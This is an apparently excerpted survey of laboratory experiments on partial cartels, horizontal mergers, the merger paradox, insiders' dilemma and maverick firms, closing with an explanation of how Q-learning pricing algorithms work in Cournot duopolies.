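A market with more than two firms can have a partial cartel, which leaves some of them out. Gomez-Martinez (2017), in *Partial Cartels and Mergers with Heterogeneous Firms*, studied a market in which 120 buyers would each pay up to 10. Three big firms could supply 80, 70 and 60 units, and three small firms could supply 20 each. Prices were whole numbers, there were no production costs, and the static Nash price was 1. Any five of the six firms could serve every buyer, so no firm had captive buyers, whereas the large firms in Fonseca and Normann's experiment did.

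If all six firms charge 10, they share the buyers in proportion to capacity. A small firm then sells about 9 units and earns 89. If it charges 9, it sells all 20 of its units and earns 180. It gains nothing by going lower, since it has no more to sell. When all three small firms charge 9, they take 60 buyers and leave 60 to the big firms, which earn 229, 200 and 171 by continuing to charge 10. That is much less than the big firms would earn if all six firms charged 10, but in the static Nash equilibrium they would earn only about 27 to 36. The big firms therefore earn more by tolerating the undercutting than by starting a price war.

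Iwan Bos and Joseph Harrington's 2010 model of partial cartels uses two conditions from earlier theory for a cartel to last. It is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. As in other models of collusion, members must also be patient enough not to cheat. A firm that cheats stays in the cartel and undercuts it without warning, whereas a firm that leaves expects the remaining members to carry on without it, if they can. Bos and Harrington found that, when firms are patient enough, those above a certain capacity join and the smaller ones undercut the cartel's price.

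A cartel of the three big firms meets both conditions in this market. If any of them left, the firms outside the cartel could serve all 120 buyers. The two remaining members would sell nothing at a price of 10, and the price would fall to 1. Each big firm therefore knows that the cartel depends on it. The cartel can hold without the small firms, and a small firm's profit would fall from 180 to about 70 if it joined.

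For the same reason, a cartel that holds too little capacity cannot raise prices. Total capacity is 270 units, so if the cartel holds 150 or less, the outsiders can serve everyone. The smallest combination of firms above that limit has 160 units, or about 60% of the total.

The critical discount factor also depends on the cartel's capacity. In a cartel with 210 units, members sell to 60 buyers and so use 60/210 of their capacity. A member that cheats sells everything it can make but earns almost nothing under punishment, so it keeps to the agreement if the discount factor is at least 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. If all six firms join, the critical discount factor is only 0.56, but any of them would gain by leaving, since the remaining members could still sell something at a price of 10. Gomez-Martinez found that cartels of big and small firms can also be stable, unlike Bos and Harrington, who assumed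 that buyers want less at higher prices. These mixed cartels require discount factors of 0.88 or more.

### How a merger can weaken a partial cartel

Gomez-Martinez compared this market with one in which the firm with 70 units had merged with a small firm, leaving capacities of 90, 80, 60, 20 and 20. The merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from capacities, from 2,209 to 2,593, which might worry a competition authority. In the model by Compte and colleagues, which assumes that every firm joins the cartel, the merger does not change the stability of collusion, because the critical discount factor remains 0.56. The theory of partial cartels predicts that the merger makes collusion less stable.

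| Cartel members, by capacity | Profits of members | Profits of outsiders | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 80, 70, 60 | 229, 200, 171 | 180 for each small firm | 0.71 |
| After: 90, 80, 60 | 313, 278, 209 | 180 for each small firm | 0.65 |
| After: 90, 80 | 106, 94 | 540 for the firm with 60, 180 for each small firm | 0.88 |

The merger brings one of the outsiders into the cartel, so the three big firms can earn more than before. But the cartel no longer depends on the smallest of the three, which has 60 units. If that firm leaves, the other two can still sell to 20 buyers at a price of 10, which earns them more than competing would. The smallest firm has a reason to leave, since it would then earn 540 instead of 209. The largest firm has to stay because the cartel would collapse without it.

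In the experiment, 176 students at the University of Amsterdam formed 32 markets of each kind. Different students played in the merged and unmerged markets. Each student played two sets of 15 rounds, with new rivals in the second set. Before rounds 1, 6 and 11, they could pay 20 points, about eight cents, to join a chat of up to five minutes. Promises made in the chat were not binding.

Partial cartels appeared in half of the markets, equally often with and without the merger. Gomez-Martinez counted a partial cartel whenever at least two firms charged 10 and still found buyers while others charged less. The firms in a market never all charged 10 in the same round, and they all joined the chat on only 11 of 192 occasions.

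Capacity differences may have helped participants work out who should join. In an earlier experiment by Clemens and Rau, firms were identical and could also form partial cartels, but every cartel included all the firms. When firms are identical, nothing indicates which should stay out, and firms that stay out earn far more than the members. In the unmerged market, the three big firms were an obvious group, and they earned about as much as the small firms that undercut them.

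Participants in the unmerged markets mostly behaved as this suggests. Big firms joined the chat more often than small ones, though the difference was clearly significant for only one of the three, and most cartels consisted of big firms alone. After the merger, small firms joined about as often as big ones, and most cartels included both.

Some cartels in the merged markets consisted of all three big firms, even though the firm with 60 units should have left. None consisted of the two largest firms alone. In a cartel of those two, the third big firm would have earned about five times as much outside it as either member, and Gomez-Martinez suggests that participants considered this unfair. If the two largest firms would not have continued the cartel without the third, the third could not count on earning 540 by leaving, so staying made sense.

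Average prices were about 20% lower in the merged markets, but this could be chance (p = 0.11). The difference was concentrated in markets where the firms in the chat held at least 60% of capacity. There, prices were more than 30% lower after the merger (p = 0.025). Where they held less, the merger made no significant difference to prices. Cartel members also kept to their agreement for longer without the merger, for an average of 8.9 of the 15 rounds compared with 4.8 in the merged markets (p = 0.015).

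The comparison of all markets is more reliable, although the difference it finds is not significant. Gomez-Martinez assigned the capacities, but participants chose whether to talk, and the merger affected those choices. Markets in which the talking firms passed the 60% threshold may therefore have differed in other ways, such as how trusting the participants were. The comparison of how long cartels lasted has the same problem, since it includes only markets where one formed. The critical discount factors are at best a rough guide to how hard each cartel was to sustain, because they assume that play might always continue, and participants knew it would end after 15 rounds.

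## How do mergers change prices and output in laboratory markets?

The experiments on capacity and on partial cartels compared separate groups of participants, none of whom saw a firm disappear. Other experiments changed the market during play, either by merging firms or by moving capacity between them. Such experiments are scarce, and Goette and Schmutzler (2009) wrote in *Merger policy* that there were very few direct laboratory studies of the subject.

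### Market power without a merger

A merger reduces the number of sellers, and it may also leave one of them able to gain by raising its price alone. Davis and Holt (1994), in *Market Power and Mergers in Laboratory Markets with Posted Prices*, separated these two changes. (Darai and colleagues call theirs a Cournot market, but the sellers chose prices.)

In the design described by Holt (2005) in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*, a simulated buyer would buy eight units at any price up to 589. The sellers could supply 11 units in all, some at low cost and some at high cost, and the competitive price was 309. The treatments differed only in who owned the units.

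| Treatment | Units each seller could supply | Concentration | Units a large seller could be sure of selling at 589 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 2,397 | 0 |
| Market power | 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 2,893 | 1 |
| Merger | 4, 4, 3 | 3,388 | 1 |

(Concentration is again the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from capacities.)

In the baseline, a seller that charged more than everyone else sold nothing, because its rivals could supply all eight units. Davis and Holt then gave two of the third seller's units to the two largest sellers. A large seller that charged 589 was now sure to sell one unit, because its rivals had only seven. Most of the sales it gave up were of high-cost units that earned little at the competitive price, so it made more profit by charging 589.

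In the session that Holt describes, participants played 30 periods with this market power and then 30 without it. One large seller charged 589 in all but one of the first nine periods, selling a single unit each time. Its expected profit would have been no higher in the static Nash equilibrium. Its rivals also raised their prices, and the other large seller reached 589 in period 9. That seller cut its price in period 10, starting a general decline, and prices later moved in cycles. After the market power was removed, the first seller tried a high price again but sold nothing, and prices fell to the competitive level.

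Market power raised prices in every session, and by more than static Nash equilibrium predicted. Holt calls the excess tacit collusion, but it could also come from undercutting cycles. Such cycles can explain, without any collusion, the high prices Fonseca and Normann found when firms had equal capacities.

Davis and Holt also merged the three smallest sellers into one firm with three units. This firm had no market power, because the two large sellers together could supply all eight units. The merger reduced the number of sellers from five to three but had little effect on prices. The transfer of capacity and the merger each raised the concentration index by 496 points, so an authority that looked only at concentration would have missed the difference between them.

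The result agrees with Hanaki and Masiliūnas, who found that the number of firms made no difference when they held incentives constant. But prices were already well above the competitive level before the merger, so they had less room to rise. Darai and colleagues argue that the experiment supports treating mergers by market leaders more severely than mergers between small firms. No large sellers merged in the experiment, though, so it supports leniency toward small firms better than severity toward market leaders.

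### Four sellers become two

Davis and Wilson (2006), in *Strategic Buyers, Horizontal Mergers and Synergies*, studied mergers that did increase market power. They ran 40 four-seller markets. Each seller could supply two units per period at a cost of 2 per unit and paid a fixed cost of 3 per period. Buyers wanted seven units at prices up to 6. In 20 of the markets, a computer did the buying and never refused an acceptable price.

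As in Fonseca and Normann's markets, the price floor depends on how much a seller can be sure of selling at the highest price. Before a merger, each seller is sure to sell one of its two units, and the floor is 4. If the four sellers merge into two, each firm is sure to sell three of its four units, and the floor rises to 5. The median static Nash price rises from 4.43 to 5.43.

After 25 periods, a monitor announced without warning that the firms had merged. The sellers drew cards to decide who would run the two new firms for another 25 periods, and those who lost their firms watched and received half the profits. In some markets the merger also lowered costs, and in the control markets nothing changed. The table covers the five markets of each kind that had simulated buyers, and uses prices from the last ten periods of each half.

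| | Predicted median price (before, after) | Observed median price (before, after) |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 4.43, 4.43 | 4.75, 4.59 |
| Merger without savings | 4.43, 5.43 | 5.50, 5.53 |
| Merger with lower fixed costs | 4.43, 5.43 | 5.35, 5.83 |
| Merger with lower unit costs | 4.43, 5.24 | 4.50, 5.04 |

The median price change was a rise of 0.43 across all merged markets, compared with 0.04 in the control markets (p = 0.02). Mergers therefore raised prices, but by less than half as much as static theory predicted.

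The main reason seems to be that many sellers were already charging high prices before they merged. In the ten markets where the merger did not lower unit costs, the median price rose from 5.42 to 5.80. On a scale from 0 at each period's static Nash price to 1 at the joint-profit-maximizing price of 6, the degree of collusion was 0.63 before the merger and 0.65 after it. This rough calculation from medians gives no sign that going from four sellers to two made collusion more successful. The price rise looks like a unilateral effect on top of the restraint sellers already showed.

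Fonseca and Normann's merger of equal firms also raised prices, but the increase was not statistically significant. Davis and Wilson could detect a change more easily because they compared each market before and after its merger, and because their mergers removed two competitors instead of one.

### Do cost savings hold prices down?

Companies that want to merge often argue that savings will benefit their customers. Whether they do depends on which costs fall. Saving on a fixed cost, such as a head office, should not affect the price, because that cost is the same whatever the firm charges. A lower unit cost makes each sale more profitable, so the firm has more reason to keep its price down to avoid losing sales.

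Davis and Wilson gave the savings in fixed cost and in unit cost the same expected value, 4.50 per firm per period. As predicted, lower fixed costs did not reduce prices. The unit cost fell from 2 to 0.71, but the predicted median price fell by only 0.19, because a firm that charged 6 would lose only one of its four sales. Even a unit cost of zero would have lowered the predicted median only to 5.14.

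After the merger, markets with lower unit costs had significantly lower prices than the other merged markets, with a median of 5.04 compared with 5.80. But their prices had also been lower before the merger, when all the markets followed the same rules, and their typical price rise was larger, at 0.52 compared with 0.26. Davis and Wilson conclude, with qualifications, that the cost saving moderated prices. Even that conclusion seems too strong, because the differences between groups of participants before the merger were several times as large as the effect they were looking for.

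In 2000, Davis and Wilson studied a market with three unequal sellers in which a cost saving changed the large seller's static Nash strategy from random high prices to the competitive price. Sellers followed such predictions under some conditions, and lower unit costs could restrain prices, but only if they applied to units that the firm might otherwise hold back from the market. Holt notes that cost savings can also create market power where there was none before.

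Davis and Wilson also studied a merger that reduced four sellers of differentiated products to three. With such products, a merger raises prices even if no seller has a capacity limit, because some of the customers who leave one product when its price rises switch to another product that the merged firm owns. Gregory Werden and Luke Froeb's Antitrust Logit Model of 1994 predicts the size of this effect by assuming that departing customers switch to the other products in proportion to market share. If four products have shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, a firm that owns one of the large products and buys the other will keep 30/70, or 43%, of the customers who leave the first for another product. If it buys a small product instead, it will keep 29%. The model also accounts for any reduction in unit costs, which reduces the incentive to raise prices.

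These markets have a static Nash equilibrium with definite prices instead of random ones, which makes forecasts easier to test. Davis and Wilson report that lower unit costs could hold down prices in this setting too. But the forecasts, like those for the simulated-buyer markets, assume that buyers take prices as given.

### Large buyers can resist

In the other 20 markets, Davis and Wilson divided the seven units between two participants, who earned the difference between 6 and the price of each unit they bought. These buyers could refuse to buy in the hope of lower prices later. They gave up little by refusing when prices were high. At a price of 5, refusing a unit reduced the buyer's earnings by 1 and the seller's by 3.

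Prices were much lower with human buyers than with simulated ones. The median was 4.00 in the first half and 4.18 in the second, compared with 4.80 and 5.44 with simulated buyers. These figures include the control markets. Mergers no longer raised prices. In five of the ten markets where mergers brought savings of either kind, prices fell by more than 0.75, though the average effect of savings was not significant.

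Participants missed many profitable sales, realising only 85% of the possible gains from trade in the first half and 82% in the second, while simulated buyers missed almost none. Buyers still seem to have earned more overall. Earning 1.82 per unit on 82% of the units averages about 1.49 per available unit, compared with 0.56 from buying every unit at 5.44. Sellers did badly, and 24 of the 80 ended with a loss before Davis and Wilson topped up their payments.

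It is unclear how the buyers achieved this. Markets where they refused more units did not have lower prices, and results varied greatly between groups. The design also made refusal unusually effective, because either buyer could leave half of the original sellers without a sale. Some real markets have such buyers. In *United States v. Country Lake Foods*, a court declined to block a dairy merger in a market where three customers bought 90% of the milk, though it also considered how easily new competitors could enter. The experiment suggests that a merger forecast can be badly wrong if it ignores customers of that size.

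### When fewer sellers do not mean higher prices

Douglas Davis, who worked on all these experiments, also ran longer markets in which the number of sellers had at best a weak effect on prices. To find out why, Davis, Korenok and Reilly (2007) compared markets with two and three equal sellers under different procedures in *Re-matching, Information and Sequencing Effects in Posted Offer Markets*. Total capacity was 12 units, and a simulated buyer would buy nine units at prices up to 6. At a unit cost of 2, the average static Nash price was 4.78 with two sellers and 3.52 with three.

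Twelve participants took part in each of 12 sessions. They played 160 periods in markets with three sellers and 160 in markets with two, and had at most 12 seconds to choose each price. In some sessions they knew the market's costs and demand, and in others they knew only their own costs and sales. They kept the same rivals in some sessions and met new ones every period in others. In a "merger", the researchers reshuffled the participants from four groups of three into six groups of two, without anyone taking over another participant's firm.

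Prices were most consistently higher with two sellers than with three when participants knew the costs and demand and met new rivals every period. These conditions are close to the assumptions of static theory but unlike most real markets, where firms face the same rivals for years and know little about those rivals' costs. Under every procedure, three sellers charged more on average than the static Nash equilibrium price. When sellers already price above that equilibrium before a merger, the merger may raise prices by less than static theory predicts, as happened in Davis and Wilson's markets.

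### Why merging should not pay in a Cournot market

Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds showed in 1983 that, in theory, a merger between firms that choose quantities can make those firms worse off even though it raises the price. Economists call this the merger paradox.

Take the earlier Cournot market in which the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1. With n equal firms at static Nash, each produces 99/(n + 1) units and earns

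99² / (n + 1)².

With three firms, each earns 1/16 of 99², or 613, so two of them together earn 1/8, or 1,225. If those two merge, the market has two equal firms, each earning 1/9 of 99², or 1,089. The merging firms' joint profit therefore falls from 1,225 to 1,089, while the third firm's profit rises from 613 to 1,089.

| | Output of the merging firms | Output of the rival | Price | Joint profit of the merging firms | Profit of the rival |
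|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 49.5 | 24.75 | 25.75 | 1,225 | 613 |
| After, if the rival does not react | 37.1 | 24.75 | 38.1 | 1,378 | 919 |
| After, at static Nash | 33 | 33 | 34 | 1,089 | 1,089 |

Before the merger, each of the two firms ignored how its output lowered the price the other received. The merged firm takes this into account and produces less. This would raise its profit if the rival's output stayed the same, but the rival responds to the higher price by producing more, and the merged firm's profit falls overall.

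With four firms, merging causes a bigger loss. Two of them together earn 2/25 of 99², or 784, before merging and 1/16 of 99², or 613, afterwards. In general, a merger of two equal firms is profitable only if they are the only two in the market. Larger mergers are profitable only if nearly all the firms join. If there are five equal firms, four have to merge to break even, and if there are ten, nine have to merge to make a gain.

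The paradox arises when each firm can already produce as much as it likes at the same unit cost, because the merged firm then gains nothing from a second plant. Capacity limits remove the paradox. When two of the three firms with capacities of 134 units each merged in Fonseca and Normann's market, their combined static Nash profit rose from 6,400 to 16,600.

Unequal costs can also make a merger profitable, because the merged firm can move all production to the cheaper plant. If a low-cost firm merges with a high-cost one in the Cournot market, the price rises by the high-cost firm's former output divided by the original number of firms. With three firms, the merger is profitable whenever the low-cost firm was producing more than four-thirds as much as the high-cost one, which requires only a fairly modest difference in costs.

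Reisinger and Zenger prove a more general version of the result about prices. In Cournot markets with unequal but constant unit costs, the price effect of a merger depends only on the smaller partner's market share and the number of firms. The concentration index can therefore be misleading in these markets too. It rises by 600 points if a firm with 60% of the market buys one with 5%, and also if two firms with about 17% each merge. In the linear market, with the same number of firms and the same total output, the second merger raises the price more than three times as much as the first.

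### Merged firms that kept their output up

In *The Merger Paradox and why Aspiration Levels Let it Fail*, Huck, Konrad and colleagues (2007) tested the paradox in Cournot markets that began with three or four firms. Partway through, they merged two of the firms without giving participants a say, unlike in experiments where participants choose whether to merge.

Total output after the merger was close to the static Nash prediction, so average prices were too. Because the merged firm and its rivals had the same costs, the theory predicted that they would produce equal amounts, but the merged firm produced significantly more. As a result, merging was not unprofitable.

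Huck and colleagues explain this by aspiration levels. An aspiration level is the profit a person regards as good enough, and someone who earns less than that tries something else. The participants in a merged firm know what their two firms used to earn together. If they cut output to the level theory predicts, they earn less than before and the merger looks like a failure, so they keep output up.

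The three-firm example shows how far this can take them if the rival always gives its most profitable reply.

| Output of the merged firm | Output of the rival | Price | Profit of the merged firm | Profit of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 33 | 34 | 1,089 | 1,089 |
| 40 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 1,180 | 870 |
| 49.5 | 24.75 | 25.75 | 1,225 | 613 |

If the merged firm produces 49.5 units, it can earn exactly what its two parts earned before, with the price and everything else unchanged. A Stackelberg leader would choose the same output, though the merged firm has no formal right to move first. At 40 units, the merged firm recovers about two-thirds of the profit lost through the merger, and total output is only 5% above the static Nash level. This may be roughly how total output can stay near the prediction while the merger stops looking unprofitable.

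The rival has little reason to retaliate, because even when the merged firm produces 40 units, the rival earns 870, well above the 613 it earned before the merger. If the participant running the rival also judges profits by past experience, 870 will seem like a good result. In the static Nash equilibrium, the rival would get most of the benefit of a merger it had no part in, and the merged firm takes some of that benefit back by producing more.

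The merger data alone would also fit other explanations, such as that participants might think a firm made from two others ought to be bigger. Huck and colleagues tested the aspiration account with control treatments and found that it also held when a new firm entered the market. Entry involves no merger, but the older firms still have a higher past profit to aspire to. If a third firm enters the example market, static Nash profit falls from 1,089 to 613 for each of the original two. If those two want to keep their old profits, they should produce more than the newcomer, although all three have the same costs. An explanation based on the size or name of a merged firm would not predict this difference.

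Earlier Cournot experiments also found that merging firms cut output less than predicted. According to Davis and Wilson, Wellford in 1990 and Davis in 2002 found little evidence that sellers noticed their new market power, and Huck and others reported in 2001 that total output fell only eventually. Davis and Wilson think market power is harder to recognise when firms choose quantities than when they choose prices. In their price-setting markets, a large firm could see that some buyers could not buy elsewhere. A firm in a Cournot market has to work out that selling less will raise the price enough to increase its profit, and it may turn out to be wrong once its rival reacts.

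Aspiration levels may also make collusion harder after a merger. The merger in this experiment leaves firms with equal costs and equal critical discount factors, but the merged firm remembers earning more than the others. An equal split, the obvious target for two firms that have always been equal, would therefore disappoint it. Pairs with unequal costs also lack an obvious split, and their total output stayed near the static Nash level too. Firms in the two-firm markets of *Two are Few and Four are Many* had no such history and did restrain output somewhat. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in other ways and some of the merged markets still had three firms. But if history matters in this way, researchers who compare separate groups of equal firms may overestimate how easily firms will collude after a real merger.

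## Which firms try to merge, and who refuses?

Researchers who impose a merger can measure its effect on prices, but cannot tell whether the firms would have agreed to it. In a few experiments, participants decided for themselves whether to merge. Most wanted to, and firms with low prices attracted more offers. But firms earning more than their rivals tended to refuse.

### When it pays to stay outside

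A firm may refuse to join a merger that would raise total profit, because it would earn more by staying out. Economists call this the insiders' dilemma. In the merger paradox, by contrast, merging reduces the profit of the firms that merge.

The Cournot example used for that paradox also illustrates the dilemma. Three equal firms earn 613 each at static Nash, while a monopolist would earn 2,450, a third more than the three together. Suppose one firm tries to buy both others. If only one target sells, the other will earn 1,089 in a two-firm market, so each target may demand 1,089. The buyer would then have to pay 2,178 and keep only 272, less than the 613 it already earns, so it would give up the plan.

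Buying the firms one at a time may help. If the first sells for 613 and the second for 1,089, the buyer keeps 748, more than it earned before. But the first seller gains nothing and the second gains 476, so each would rather sell last.

Lindqvist and Stennek (2005), in *The Insiders' Dilemma*, found support for this idea in the laboratory. Participants also failed to complete some mergers that theory predicted, because these required an unequal split of the gains. Lindqvist and Stennek attribute this to concerns about fairness or relative performance. In the example, an equal split of the monopoly profit, which may seem fair, would give each firm 817, less than the 1,089 that a firm could earn by being the only one to refuse.

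A merger may hurt outsiders, for instance by making the merged firm a much stronger competitor. Fridolfsson and Stennek (1999), in *Why Mergers Reduce Profits and Raise Share Prices*, show that firms may then merge to avoid being left out. Suppose three firms earn 100 each, and a merger of two would leave each partner with 90 and the outsider with 60. If investors expect a merger but don't know which firms will take part, they value each firm at 80, the average of the three outcomes. When two firms announce a merger, each partner's value rises from 80 to 90, although its profit falls from 100 to 90.

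### Letting participants choose

Darai and colleagues tested whether firms merge because they have failed to collude, using the simple Bertrand market described at the start, with four identical firms and 300 buyers. In the static Nash equilibrium, the price is close to zero whether there are two, three or four firms. In theory, an outsider therefore gains nothing when others merge, unless the remaining firms collude, so the insiders' dilemma disappears.

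Participants played five phases of ten periods, with two minutes for merger offers between phases. Before making offers, they saw everyone's prices and profits from the previous phase. A buyer paid nothing up front but offered the seller an equal share of the merged firm's future profits. A seller who accepted gave up all further decisions. If the merged firm later merged with another, all the original owners shared the profits equally. Each participant could join only one merger between one phase and the next, so a market needed at least two rounds of mergers to become a monopoly.

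Firms could earn much more by merging. A monopolist charging 100 earned 30,000 points per period, which gave each of the four original owners 7,500 points, or 1.50 Swiss francs. At the average price in four-firm markets, each firm earned about 0.35 francs per period.

The experiment took place in Zurich in 2014 with 148 participants, including those in three other treatments of seven markets each. One treatment had no mergers, one added written chat before every period, and one did not allow monopolies. (The session sizes that Darai and colleagues give imply 16 markets in the main treatment, but their results cover 23.)

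All 23 markets had at least one merger. After the first merger phase, seven still had four firms, eight had three and eight had two. By the last phase, 19 were monopolies.

| Firms left | Average price, main treatment | Average price with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 99 |
| 3 | 11 | 100 |
| 2 | 44 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 100 |

Darai and colleagues see strong evidence of coordinated effects in these prices, but most of the increase came from monopolies, which have no rivals to collude with. Prices were also higher with two firms than with four, which would be a coordinated effect because the static Nash price hardly changes. However, that difference almost disappears when Darai and colleagues control for the period in which each price was set, and the estimate is very imprecise.

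Prices were lower with three firms than with four, which is also odd. The firms' own choices about merging may explain this. Four-firm markets where firms were about to merge had an average price of 17.5, compared with 36.2 in the others. This difference could be chance (p = 0.17), but if it is real, the more competitive markets became three-firm markets and the more collusive ones kept all four firms. Experiments that impose mergers avoid this problem.

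### Who got offers and who accepted them

Participants made more merger offers when prices were low. Other things being equal, they made about 1.1 more offers in the next merger phase if a market's average price was 10 lower, and about 1.1 more if its highest asking price was 10 higher. Offers were therefore most common where some firms were trying to charge a high price and others were undercutting them.

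Competition authorities use the term "maverick" for a firm that keeps cutting prices when its rivals would rather not, and they try to prevent rivals from buying such firms. For example, the European Commission allowed T-Mobile Austria to merge with tele.ring, an aggressive price-cutter, only after the companies promised to sell major tele.ring assets to an independent competitor. The Commission insisted on this even though the merged firm would not have been the largest in the market.

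Mavericks attracted more offers in the experiment, and Darai and colleagues call them the predominant receivers. But the estimated effect is modest, with a firm that charged 10 less than the average receiving about 0.2 more offers per merger phase.

The extra offers in competitive markets did not lead to more mergers. Darai and colleagues give no totals for offers or acceptances, but their samples imply that firms had at least one offer on 175 of 215 possible occasions. The number of firms left at the end implies between 61 and 65 mergers, so participants accepted an offer on about a third of those 175 occasions.

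A firm was less likely to accept a merger offer if it had been earning more than its rivals. Once Darai and colleagues accounted for profit, undercutting made no difference to whether a firm accepted. Mavericks seem to have refused because undercutting had been profitable for them.

The insiders' dilemma returned because prices stayed well above zero, so refusing to merge could make sense. If three firms have merged and the fourth joins them, its owner can expect 7,500 points per period, which it could also earn alone by selling to all 300 buyers at a price of 25. The average price in two-firm markets was 44, so buyers spent about 13,200 points per period. An outsider that won more than 57% of those sales would earn less by joining.

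The rules for offers probably made refusals more common, because a buyer could offer only an equal share, however much the other firm was earning. Buyers in real markets can offer a successful rival more, although Lindqvist and Stennek's results suggest that an unequal division also creates difficulties.

The treatment with chat also tests whether mergers replace failed collusion. Participants who could talk colluded almost perfectly, yet five of the seven markets became monopolies. In their messages, participants most often explained that collusion might break down in the last periods and that a merger would prevent this. The other two markets kept all four firms and still charged monopoly prices. When monopoly was not allowed, six of seven markets merged until they had two firms. Participants evidently wanted to merge even when collusion was working, and even when they could not form a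 monopoly.

### Why not pay an aggressive rival to leave?

In theory, buying a maverick, a particularly tough competitor, should be especially attractive. Darai and colleagues cite a 1989 model by John Kwoka in which a Cournot merger is more likely to be profitable if it absorbs such a firm. In *Maverick* (2020), Engel and Ockenfels studied mavericks in an experiment that ended with a chance to buy one out.

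Two firms with no production costs first competed for ten periods in a Cournot market where the price was 100 minus total output. A third participant watched, then joined them for another ten periods. Before the final ten periods, each original firm stated the most it would pay the entrant to leave, and the entrant stated the least it would accept. The computer picked one of the original firms at random. If that firm's maximum was high enough, it alone paid the entrant's minimum.

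In the static Nash equilibrium, each firm earns 1,111 per period when there are two firms and 625 when there are three. The entrant should therefore ask for at least 625 per period to leave, but its departure raises the buyer's profit by only 486. The other original firm also gains 486, without paying anything. The buyout could be profitable for both original firms, but only if they shared the price.

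An aggressive entrant harms its rivals more, but it also costs more to remove. Engel and Ockenfels model a rivalistic entrant, which wants both to earn a lot and to earn more than others.

| | Output of entrant | Output of each original firm | Profit of entrant | Profit of each original firm | Gain to each original firm if the entrant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entrant | 25 | 25 | 625 | 625 | 486 |
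| Mildly rivalistic entrant | 33.3 | 22.2 | 741 | 494 | 617 |

The rivalistic entrant commits to a large output, much like a Stackelberg leader, and its rivals respond by producing less. Its departure is worth 617 to each of them, but it would want at least 741 to leave, and probably more if it dislikes seeing them earn more than it does.

Engel and Ockenfels predicted that nobody would buy out the entrant, and the results confirmed this. In their working paper (2013), they conclude that mavericks did not create enough incentive for a buyout in this setting. Darai and colleagues suggest that social comparison may also matter, since the firm that pays ends up with less than the one that does not. But the payoffs alone would have ruled out a buyout, so the result is little evidence for social comparison. The result also depends on the rule that one firm pays for the whole buyout. In the Zurich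 experiment, where a buyer gave up a share of future profits and could later buy the remaining firms, participants did try to acquire mavericks.

### Is a maverick made by its costs or by its manager?

Some explanations of mavericks concern the firm's circumstances. A firm with low costs or spare capacity gains more by undercutting, and a firm in financial trouble may care less about future profits. Engel and Ockenfels point out that low costs and large capacity should give a maverick a large market share, whereas authorities often describe mavericks as small. The high-cost firms that may have resisted output cuts in the 1992 Cournot experiment were also small. Engel and Ockenfels therefore tested whether a manager's temperament could be enough to make a firm a maverick.

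A few days before the market experiment, participants made 32 choices about dividing money with a stranger. In one, they could give each person 354 points, or take 397 and leave the other person 304. The nine most rivalistic participants, who would give up some money to get further ahead, became entrants. For comparison, Engel and Ockenfels also chose 11 selfish entrants, who cared only about their own earnings, and 11 who disliked earning more than others. All firms had the same costs, and no participant knew how the entrants had been chosen.

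On average, the entrant's temperament made no difference to output, and Engel and Ockenfels found an effect only when they accounted for how competitive the market had been before entry. Their estimates imply that if the original pair had colluded perfectly, the price after entry would be about 45 if the entrant disliked being ahead, but about 34 if the entrant was either rivalistic or selfish. Collusion may therefore survive entry only if the entrant is unusually considerate.

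Engel and Ockenfels found one difference between selfish and rivalistic entrants. After a rivalistic participant entered, the original firms produced less than their earlier behaviour predicted, as if giving way. The gap was 2.4 units per firm excluding the last period (p = 0.002), but only 1.6 and not significant including it (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence that a competitive temperament makes an entrant a maverick, because there were only nine rivalistic entrants and most were only mildly rivalistic.

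Darai and colleagues did not measure temperament. Their firms were identical, so costs and capacities cannot explain why some charged less, but luck, skill or confusion could. Fruits (2020), in *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness*, objects that a "low bidder" may be a winner who sees no reason to share the profits, or a novice who does not understand that merging to monopoly is most profitable. The winner explanation fits the finding that profitable firms refused to merge. The novice explanation fits less well, because firms that undercut without earning higher profits were no more likely to refuse. Fruits also notes that about 80% of the markets ended as monopolies, so most mavericks eventually merged.

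These experiments cannot show how much differences in costs and capacities matter, because they held both equal across firms. A 2009 auction experiment by Jin Li and Charles Plott, which Engel and Ockenfels describe, did change incentives. Once eight bidders were colluding perfectly, Li and Plott secretly made two items more valuable to some bidders for two periods. Those bidders began to compete for the items, others retaliated, and a price war followed, but the bidders later returned to collusion.

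Real firms can also stop behaving like mavericks. In early 2000, Continental Airlines twice tried to raise American fares by $20 to $40 per round trip. Five large airlines matched the increases but withdrew them when Northwest refused to follow. Days later, Northwest raised its own fares by a similar amount, and the other large airlines quickly did the same.

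## Do pricing algorithms respond to inequality as people do?

Algorithms that set prices or quantities by trial and error can learn to collude tacitly without being told to. In Cournot markets, people whose firms have unequal costs mostly produce close to the static Nash output unless they can talk. In the main experiment with algorithms, output fell well below the static Nash level whether costs were equal or not, but the extra profit shrank as costs became more unequal and disappeared in the most unequal market.

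### How a Q-learning algorithm chooses

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a simple method in which the algorithm keeps a table of estimated values. In the Cournot duopolies that Martin and colleagues simulated, each algorithm could choose from 16 outputs (0, 3, 6 and so on up to 45 units). It stored what both firms had produced in the last round, which gave 16 × 16 = 256 possible situations. Its table had a row for each situation and a column for each output. Each entry estimated the total profit, now and later, from choosing that output in that situation.

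After every round, the algorithm corrects the one entry it has just used. The new estimate is 85% of the old one plus 15% of what the latest round suggests, which is the profit just earned plus 0.95 times the best estimate in the next row. The 0.95 is the discount factor. If the old estimate was 12,000, the profit was 700 and the best estimate in the next row is 12,400, the new estimate is

0.85 × 12,000 + 0.15 × (700 + 0.95 × 12,400) = 12,072.

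The algorithm begins by choosing at random and gradually shifts to the output with the highest estimate. In these simulations, the chance of a random choice fell to 50% after about 200,000 rounds and to 1% after about 1.35 million. Learning ended when the best choice in every row had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

Such an algorithm has no information about demand or its rival's profit. But it remembers the last round, so it can learn to keep its output low after both firms have done so and to raise it after its rival has produced more, which works as a punishment.

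### Unequal costs in a Cournot market

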